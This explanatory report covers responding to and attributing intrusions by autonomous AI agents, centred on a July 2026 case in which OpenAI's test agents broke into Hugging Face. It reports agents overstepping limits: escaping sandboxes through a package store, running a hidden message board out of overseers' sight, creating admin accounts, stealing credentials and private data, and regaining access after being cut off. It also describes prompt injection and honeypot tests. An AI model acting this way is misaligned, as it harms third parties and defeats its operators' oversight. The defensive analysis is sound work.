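# Responding to and attributing intrusions by autonomous AI agents

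## Intrusion response, attribution and AI agents: the basic terms

An intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. Incident response is the work of finding an intrusion, stopping it and repairing the damage. Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated confidence, about who or what is responsible. Security teams developed both practices with human intruders in mind. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands. Agents can now choose and carry out the steps of a break-in themselves, sometimes without a person ordering the break-in. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

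Anyone dealing with an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent needs the vocabularies of both incident response and agent development, which do not yet fit together well.

### The stages of incident response

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) set out the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3). They divide the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover what an organisation does before an incident, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of phases carried out by a separate team. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a team usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues recommend that teams share many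 lessons as soon as they learn them.

NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build on that guidance in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is for organisations that train or test AI agents. It has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Reporting is a separate stage, whereas Nelson and colleagues include it in Respond and Recover.

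An invented case shows what the stages involve. Harrow is a firm of forty people that sells appointment software to dentists.

Harrow prepares well before any break-in. It keeps backups and copies its logs, the record of what happens on each machine, to a separate server. It also writes down who may switch off the booking service in the middle of the night. Nelson and colleagues say an incident response policy should specify that kind of authority.

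Detection starts when monitoring software raises an alert at ten past two one Tuesday. A developer's account has logged in from an unfamiliar address and is reading files on the build server, the machine that assembles new versions of the software. So far this is only an event, which the guide defines as any observable occurrence on a computer system, and the developer may be travelling. An event is an incident if it endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks the law or the firm's security rules, or is about to do either. The analyst on call phones the developer, who was asleep at the time of the login, so Harrow declares an incident.

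The response starts with triage, which means deciding whether an alert is real, how bad it is and what to do first. The next step is containment, which means keeping the intrusion from spreading. The analyst disables the developer's account and takes the build server off the network. Once the intruder has lost access, the defenders can no longer learn anything from it, so some organisations steer an attacker into a decoy environment and watch. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department before trying this, and they warn that the attacker may use the extra time to gain more access or reach other systems.

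Harrow decides not to watch the intruder and searches its other machines. A superficial search can let an incident continue on machines that nobody has checked. The analyst finds that the intruder copied a second password from the build server, used it to open the customer database and left a small program behind. Harrow deletes the program, replaces both passwords and closes the gap the intruder came in through. The guide calls this eradication.

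To recover, Harrow checks that the intruder did not also tamper with the server's backup, then rebuilds the server from it. It watches the restored machine for a while, declares the incident over and writes an account of what happened and what it would do differently.

Reporting happens throughout the response. Nelson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of communication: coordination among responders, formal notification of regulators and affected parties, public statements, and the sharing of technical details with other organisations, which is usually voluntary. Harrow tells the dentists whose patients appear in the database, checks which laws require it to notify a regulator, and passes the intruder's network address to other firms in its industry.

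### Words for what an intruder does

The developer's password is a credential. The broadest definition in NIST's glossary entry for the term is "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority", which covers passwords, digital keys and access tokens. When an intruder uses a valid credential, the machine treats the intruder as the credential's owner.

Several of the other terms come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one machine to another inside the victim's network, in Harrow's case from the build server to the database. Command and control is the communication through which an intruder directs machines it has already broken into. If the small program on Harrow's server contacted an outside address every few minutes for instructions, that traffic was command and control.

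The outside address and the program's file are both indicators of compromise, traces that show a known intruder was present. Nelson and colleagues define the term a little more loosely, as technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have happened. Their more cautious wording is useful because innocent people can use the same address.

Tactics, techniques and procedures describe behaviour at three levels of detail. A tactic is the broadest, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of doing that, such as searching files for stored passwords, and a procedure is exactly how one intruder did it. Analysts produce threat intelligence by gathering such material from many sources and interpreting it to inform decisions. If three other firms had seen the same address and habits in the previous month, and an analyst had connected the cases, Harrow's monitoring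 software might have raised its alert at the first login.

This vocabulary is based on the assumption that an adversary acts for a reason. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of a technique, meaning the adversary's reason for performing an action. MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 to document advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups of people who stay inside a network for a long time, and every entry in the list of tactics begins with what the adversary is trying to do. This wording suits a single step by an AI agent well enough, as in "the agent read the files to find a password", but it doesn't explain why the agent was in Harrow's network at all. With a human group, investigators could usually assume that some person had a reason for the intrusion.

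### What an AI agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A model cannot log in to anything on its own. The software around it, called the harness (NIST, NSA and CISA call it scaffolding), gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. Many models also write out their reasoning before each action, in text that researchers call the chain of thought.

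The main difference between an AI agent and an ordinary automated attack program is that the agent's model works out the steps itself instead of following steps written in advance. The operator supplies a goal, often a vague one. Some agents also start sub-agents and assign them parts of the task.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance on such systems by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies particularly emphasise privileges, meaning what the agent's accounts and tools allow it to do, because these directly determine how much harm it can cause. They also point to a weakness that follows from the loop. Everything an agent reads, including web pages and emails written by strangers, reaches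 the model as text, and the model may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Planting such sentences is called prompt injection.

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. Few sandboxes are completely closed, because many tasks require some network access. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to limit that access to a strict list of permitted destinations where they can, and to route it through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the sandbox's set-up. The advice is voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

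Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harmful acts. Some are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and others are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that carefully worded input can trick an agent into bypassing its safeguards, and that even without such input, agents may bypass their standing instructions to reach a goal.

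### The parties

Suppose the intruder at Harrow was an agent. Harrow is the victim. A small data company started the agent and gave it a task, so that company is the operator. It rented access to the agent's model from a cloud business, the model provider, which got the model from the laboratory that developed it.

The evidence is split among Harrow, the operator and the model provider. Harrow's logs show logins and opened files. The operator has the wording of the task and, if the harness kept a record, every command the agent issued. The model provider has the usage records, which may include the model's input and output text. Harrow can't see the operator's or the provider's records without asking for them, and at this point it doesn't know whom to ask.

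One party can also hold more than one of these roles. A laboratory that tests its own model, as OpenAI was doing in July 2026, may be both operator and model provider, so that one company holds nearly all the records the victim lacks. If the operator has instead downloaded an open-weight model, whose files anybody can run without the developer seeing the use, there is no model provider, and the only usage records are the operator's.

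Who owes what to whom among these parties is unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, summarised the findings of a meeting in May that drew more than 400 participants. It listed clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users as future work, along with an update of SP 800-61 itself. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a label that US agencies now use where most writers say AI. In practice it covers ordinary agents. The slides that Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, prepared for the same day in May still had the older term.)

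### What acted, who set it going, and whether anyone wanted it

Nelson and colleagues ask investigators to establish what happened in an incident, how it happened and why. When the intruder is a person, identifying them tends to answer most of these questions. The thief who logged in with a stolen password also decided to start the intrusion and wanted the data. If the thief works for a government, the government gave the order and wanted the data, so identifying the employer largely settles the motive as well.

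With an agent, these become three separate questions: what acted, who set it going, and whether anyone wanted the result. The first is technical, and a full answer includes both the model and the harness. Knowing the model does not identify the operator, since a popular model has many customers. Sometimes nobody wanted the result. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts, even though nobody wanted the system left unprotected.

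Two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) listed the roles AI can play in an incident. AI can be the victim, deceive people on behalf of an attacker or a defender, or increase what either can do, for example by running a whole campaign of attacks by itself. An agent that breaks in while serving neither side is hard to place on that list.

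Three terms cover the possibilities for Harrow's intruder:

- A directed agent is one whose operator told it to break in.
- A hijacked agent is one that an outsider turned against its operator's wishes, for example through planted text.
- An uninstructed agent broke in although neither its operator nor any outsider told it to.

Harrow's logs might look the same in all three cases, and the tests for telling them apart need a separate discussion. In each case Harrow has a cybersecurity incident, because NIST defines that term by what happens to the target. NIST, NSA and CISA have added the term "SI control incident", which is defined by what happens at the source. An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. The agencies count an action that follows from planted text as instructed. If the data company's agent went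 into Harrow's database unprompted, Harrow has a cybersecurity incident and the data company has an SI control incident, quite possibly without knowing it.

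## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face was in Harrow's position and OpenAI was in the data company's. Hugging Face had been broken into and didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI's agents were acting outside the limits it had set, but it didn't know they had reached another company. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July, and the two companies discovered a week later that they were dealing with the same event.

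### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's own machines process the datasets that users upload to its platform. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a notice dated 16 July, the company described how an intruder had turned that processing against it. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses and ran the intruder's code on a processing machine. The intruder then took control of the underlying computer, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters, all over one weekend. (A cluster is a group of computers that one piece of software manages together.)

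Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when an AI system connected several signals in its security logs, any one of which might have passed unnoticed. The system uses a language model to sort real signals from daily noise. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early probing produced only weak signals, each below the level at which a team would normally escalate it.

The notice does not give the time of the first alert. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but the intruder had been in its production systems, the ones that serve users, since the previous Saturday. Among other repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Both details suggest that the weekend delayed the defenders.

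The agent regained access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face cut the agent off on 13 July. The company then closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

The responders used AI agents to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents ran on an open-weight model because the hosted commercial models the responders tried first had refused the job. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days.

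The resulting timeline did not show who was responsible. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a harness meant for security research, but it did not know which model the system used. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions. It did not consider the actual source, a laboratory testing its own models with the safeguards deliberately lowered.

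OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents were its own by the time Hugging Face published its full technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Hugging Face's accompanying animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

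Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from "the agent's logs on a code sandbox", according to a passage reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The sandbox belonged to a third party and the agents had taken it over first, so nearly 5,000 of the recovered actions date from before the intruder entered Hugging Face's production systems. Press accounts gave the length of the intrusion as either four and a half days or two and a half days, and Hugging Face itself had to correct its wording, as Dubach explained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The longer figure covers the whole recovered campaign, and the shorter one covers only the time inside Hugging Face. The total number of actions is a much better measure of the agents' activity than of the harm they did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the report, said that the agent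 "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, as Fortune (2026) reported in late July.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's account starts more than two months earlier. The company published it in a technical report on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a weakness in software and exploit it. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

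The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which could access the internet to fetch packages. Every agent with access to the store could therefore reach a machine that was online.

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May agents had used a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day other OpenAI agents, going through a separate web cache, created a repository on Hugging Face using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. This happened more than six weeks before the July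 intrusion, in an unrelated piece of research, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two are connected.

An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access at about this time.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was systematically checking which network services would respond. Agents in an ExploitGym run had obtained administrator rights in Artifactory the day before. The responders' diagnosis was largely right. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network, but the on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

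OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible explanation is that responders would expect a test of hacking ability to trigger hacking alerts. Once they knew the source was ExploitGym, they may have thought that explained the alert, even though the agents were supposed to attack the test's targets, not OpenAI's own package store.

The run went on for another week, until the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. During the recovery on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and other signs that somebody had full control of the store. This time OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a new copy, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the weakness to JFrog. The new copy came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July,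 less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

Accounts of this repair changed over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, reported that the company had cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published three weeks later, stated that the rebuild had cleared the board only as a side effect. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know that the board existed or what it meant.

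The later version explains much better why the repair failed. The responders treated the case as a break-in to a package store and fixed the vulnerability. They did not deal with the agents, which were still working on the same kind of task and had already learned in training to look for such vulnerabilities. One team at OpenAI had known about the message board since late May, and the on-call staff had known since 27 June, but the people who decided to restart the evaluations did not know about it.

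OpenAI has since conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) centres on this admission. OpenAI also estimates that its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. There are two reasons to discount this estimate a little. OpenAI improved its monitoring with the hindsight of its own investigation, so the system should do well on this particular case. And an alert did reach the responders on 27 June, but they looked into it and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within thirty minutes that an alert is false, which addresses the June mistake more directly than the monitoring does.

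### The break-in and the damage

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were extremely hard, and some may have been impossible. Agents that were stuck reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions and searched for them there. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents. All 14 allowed the holder to upload files.

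At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face production machine processed a dataset that an agent had prepared, and disclosed some of the machine's configuration, including credentials. At 16:07, an agent was running commands on a production machine. Around midnight, the agents had read-only access to one cluster, equivalent to an administrator's view. Early the next morning, they showed that they could also start their own privileged programs in connected clusters. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

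Hugging Face dates the agent's last recovered action to 14:14 on 13 July. That is just under 58 hours after the first disclosure on the 11th, consistent with Hugging Face's figure of about two and a half days. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records do not match everywhere. Dubach, following Hugging Face's report, says the agents ran a command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed case of such control, in the application on Modal, to 11:34 that day. If both entries refer to the same machine, one record is missing several hours.

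The confirmed damage at Hugging Face was as follows:

- **Machines.** The agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one underlying computer and administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster.
- **Credentials.** They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and internal messaging platform, along with dozens of keys to outside services.
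- **Source code.** They downloaded four private code repositories.
- **Customer content.** They read selected rows of private datasets and downloaded private files, according to OpenAI. One was a 731 MB file, taken from a user's account, for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym.

The agents took private material and placed some of it in public repositories on Hugging Face, including a small number of rows from a private dataset and an archive that they had encrypted and split into five parts. Anyone could in principle have downloaded the rows.

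Hugging Face checked the software it publishes and found it clean. It also found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. On 13 July, however, the agents changed a private code repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and set off the repository's automatic checks, which ran a small program that contacted the network. The request was closed while still a draft, and nothing from it went into a release.

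The incident also affected customers of other companies. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one customer's assets. Modal's own platform was not breached. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service, during the incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data, and they only read from the other two.

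OpenAI still ranked the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models in a later overview, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

### How the two investigations met

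OpenAI read Hugging Face's notice and got in touch the next day, 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July.) Nobody at OpenAI appears to have connected the notice with the company's own tests. The notice described an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a security-research harness, that had attacked over the previous weekend. OpenAI had been running agents on a hacking test that weekend, and twelve days earlier it had found that such agents had taken over its package store. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, and OpenAI's report does not explain why the company took until 20 July to make it.

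The internal alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were now breaking further into OpenAI's own research network, partly with keys that earlier agents had left there. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account.

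OpenAI's investigators then worked backwards from the alert. An earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored on an outside software-package platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The file led them to one user account on that platform. Agents had found the account's leaked credentials online and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store tools, stolen credentials and data.

On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from this account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials so that the old ones would stop working. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. OpenAI had therefore found in its agents' storage the same stolen credentials that Hugging Face had found in an attacker's possession.

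Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

The three matches differ in strength. The agents had found many Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, where any other thief could have found them too, and OpenAI wrote only that the overlap made a common incident "possible". The account at Organization 1 is better evidence because both companies had identified it independently, but its credentials had also leaked publicly. The server name points to OpenAI in particular, because the server was internal to OpenAI's research environment and an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to leave its name in Hugging Face's logs. Together, the three matches made coincidence very unlikely, and OpenAI could later check the match against its agents' records.

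Each company therefore had evidence that meant little without the other's. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face discovered the server name. If its responders had already seen the name by 17 July, asking one more question during the customer call might have settled the matter three days earlier.

OpenAI's containment was broad once it began. In the first hours of 20 July its responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Later that day OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but another copy from that family turned up on 29 July, still handling a little traffic.

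### Three accounts of who noticed

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Its statement described how the models had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then continued, "OpenAI’s security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." It gave no date for the discovery.

Reuters published a different account within days, citing people familiar with the investigation. According to the passages quoted in Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew of it. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* reports that Reuters had also learned of an attempt to break out of the sandbox on 9 July. OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them, according to Gridinsoft's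 *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. The August report made it possible to compare all three accounts.

| | OpenAI, 21 July | Reuters, late July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI found out | Its security team found the activity internally | Only after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | Alert on 19 July about other activity; link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| First contact between the companies | No date | On or around 20 July | 17 July as a customer; 20 July about credentials |
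| Earlier signs of trouble | None | Escape attempt on 9 July | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |

Reuters was right on the main point. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems and seven days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Fortune (2026) treated this week-long gap as one of the main findings in its coverage of the August report. Reuters dated the companies' first conversation about the hack to around 20 July, but OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about it as a customer on 17 July. This may be one of the inaccuracies OpenAI had in mind. The earlier contact hardly helps OpenAI's case, because the company was asking as a possible victim.

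The sentence in the July statement is true only on a narrow reading. OpenAI's security team discovered anomalous activity internally on 19 July, but this was the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI now says was "not part of" the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Readers would naturally have taken "this anomalous activity" to mean the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI recognised only with Hugging Face's help. The statement also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems before the two teams were in contact. The more serious omission was the earlier warnings, which OpenAI did not mention on 21 July. It may not yet have connected them, since its investigation was only two days old.

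There is still no independent account of those warnings. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the outside inquiry by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and not OpenAI's handling of the alerts in May, June and early July.

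## Triage: recognising and containing an agent

By 16 July Hugging Face could tell that its intruder was an AI agent, but did not know whose. Responders can often recognise an agent from their own logs. Knowing early helps, because defenders have less time to respond to an agent and more to clean up afterwards. But most of the first steps are the same for an agent and a person, so responders can start on them before they know which one they are dealing with.

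### Signs of an agent

Some of the best recent evidence comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its report *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 24 November 2026) describes attackers whose agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September, against targets in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. In every case the attackers got in through a vulnerable web application, left a small program there that let them run commands, and then handed the work to an agent. People directed all of these agents, so an agent acting without instructions might leave different traces.

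Speed is the most obvious sign of an agent, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In one campaign, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds when a person was in control. Another campaign produced more than 8,000 commands in 12 days, or about one every two minutes. The recovered actions in the Hugging Face case averaged one every 22 seconds, and one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. An ordinary script can run far faster than any of these because it does not wait for a model to read each result and write the next command. A better clue is a steady pace that continues through the night while each command depends on the result of the last, though people working in shifts could also produce this pattern.

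Agents also tend to try many things at once. CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was investigating an attack in which somebody used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in under ten hours. Scanners, which test large numbers of addresses for weaknesses, also work in parallel, but they usually make the same attempt everywhere, whereas several agents may try different approaches at once. What one agent session discovers may also soon turn up in another. In July one OpenAI agent found a way to make a Hugging Face machine disclose its files, and agents in separate test runs then reproduced it. A human team sharing discoveries in a group chat could produce the same pattern, though probably more slowly.

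An intruder's response to failure is more informative. A script repeats itself or moves down a fixed list, while an agent can read the error and try something else. Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), lists "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced" among the main changes that agents bring. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an earlier case in which an agent responded to failed attempts by researching known vulnerabilities and choosing more valuable ones. A skilled person would do this too, and the attacker in that campaign mixed autonomous and manual work. Despite this adaptability, Unit 42 could confirm only three successful break-ins among more than 460 targets.

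Code can also contain signs that an agent was involved. The agents in the November study left section headings and notes on their reasoning in their scripts. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two public repositories that the July agents had used for storage. Its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* covers a catalogue of 547 objects from them, including source code for dozens of separately named families of tools and four different command-and-control systems. A single human team would have little reason to build four such systems, but agents that only partly coordinate might well do so. Comments alone are much weaker evidence. They may show that a model wrote the code, but people often use models to write code, and a person may have run it by hand. An intruder can also easily add fake comments to make investigators suspect an AI company.

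Finally, models sometimes state wrong guesses as fact. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its model Claude, while carrying out most of a spying campaign for a human group, had sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. In a victim's logs, this might look like repeated logins to an account that has never existed, or a search for a file in a common location that the victim doesn't use. But an old script written for a different victim makes similar mistakes, and so does a beginner following a tutorial. A note reporting success beside a result that shows failure would be better evidence of an agent, but responders see such notes only if they recover the intruder's files.

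A honeypot, a decoy machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, offers a more direct test. In 2024 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, put honeypots online and planted instructions in the text the honeypots returned to visitors. A script would ignore the instructions and a person would take a while to respond, whereas a language model might obey almost at once. In about three months the group recorded more than eight million attack attempts and only eight visitors that looked like AI agents. That count is a baseline from before agents were common among attackers. The method probably works less well now, because developers train models to resist planted instructions. A visitor that obeys quickly is probably an agent, but one that doesn't obey could be a script, a person or an agent that resisted the instructions.

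The logs may also record both a person's actions and an agent's. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a separate campaign that used Cairn, an open-source agent framework. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to, or retrieved data from, ten of them.

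A lack of noise is poor evidence that no agent is present. Researchers can only study intrusions that somebody noticed, so quiet agents may be missing from all this evidence. Kramarz (2026), of Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes* that most public attacks by agents so far resemble penetration tests, authorised break-ins in which testers make little effort to hide. Kramarz expects agents' attacks to become quieter once people train or prompt agents to stay hidden.

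During triage, a moderate suspicion that the intruder is an agent is enough to treat it as one, because missing an agent is much worse than wrongly suspecting one. If Harrow, the dental software firm, treats a person as an agent, it responds faster and searches more widely than necessary. But it may leave part of the response until the morning if it mistakes an agent for a person.

### CISA's alert and Countershift

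CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, lists five agentic offensive frameworks that attackers have used: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. These frameworks are ready-made harnesses for automated attack or security testing. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

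CISA's main point is that attackers using the frameworks rely on the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities as before, but work faster, reach more organisations and try a greater variety of routes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which CISA recommends, calls machine-speed intrusions "a new paradigm", which is compatible with CISA's view if the new part is the pace. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly describes the autonomy in the July case as new but the techniques as mundane.

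CISA's advice to install security updates promptly would not have stopped one step in the July case, when OpenAI's agents discovered weaknesses in Artifactory that its maker did not know about and so had not fixed. CISA's advice to divide networks into separate parts and give each account as little access as possible is more useful against such weaknesses, because those measures limit the damage whichever weakness the intruder finds.

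CISA tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine. Outgoing traffic deserves particular attention because the July agents sent their commands and results through ordinary public services. noze points out that a filter based on the reputation of web addresses would not have raised an alarm. A build server that suddenly starts posting to a public file-sharing site is suspicious even if the site is reputable. Somebody also has to connect the signals. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had registered something, but the company had not ranked the alerts highly enough or connected them while the attack was developing.

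CISA also asks organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Preapproval matters because an agent running one command every 10.5 seconds would run about 170 in the half hour it might take an analyst to reach a manager by phone. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets before anyone began to stop them.

Testing matters because containment can itself do damage. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos on the person who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility. Unless the utility has already tested the disconnection, that person may first have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply.

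Advance approval also has a risk, because a false alarm could shut down a working service, and an intruder who understood the rules could trigger the shutdown on purpose. A sensible compromise is to let whoever is on duty take small, reversible actions, such as disabling one account or isolating one machine, and to leave the shutdown of a whole service to a named person who can be woken up. Harrow had already written down who may switch off its booking service at night, but it would also need a list of what the analyst may do without calling that person.

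The FBI gives similar advice in Countershift, a campaign it launched at the start of December. It will run for 90 days through all 55 of the bureau's field offices, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*. gHale (2026), in *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*, lists its six steps:

1. Defend at machine speed. Decide beforehand who can act in an emergency, cut off accounts that an attacker has taken over, and confirm after a warning that every affected system is protected.
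2. Secure machine identities, the passwords and keys built into software. Know what each one can reach and how to shut it off.
3. Check software updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a harmful one quickly.
4. Limit what AI tools can do, require a person's approval for important decisions, and use the tools for defence.
5. Confirm who people are before giving them access.
6. Plan how to keep essential services running, and make sure that systems are safe before bringing them back.

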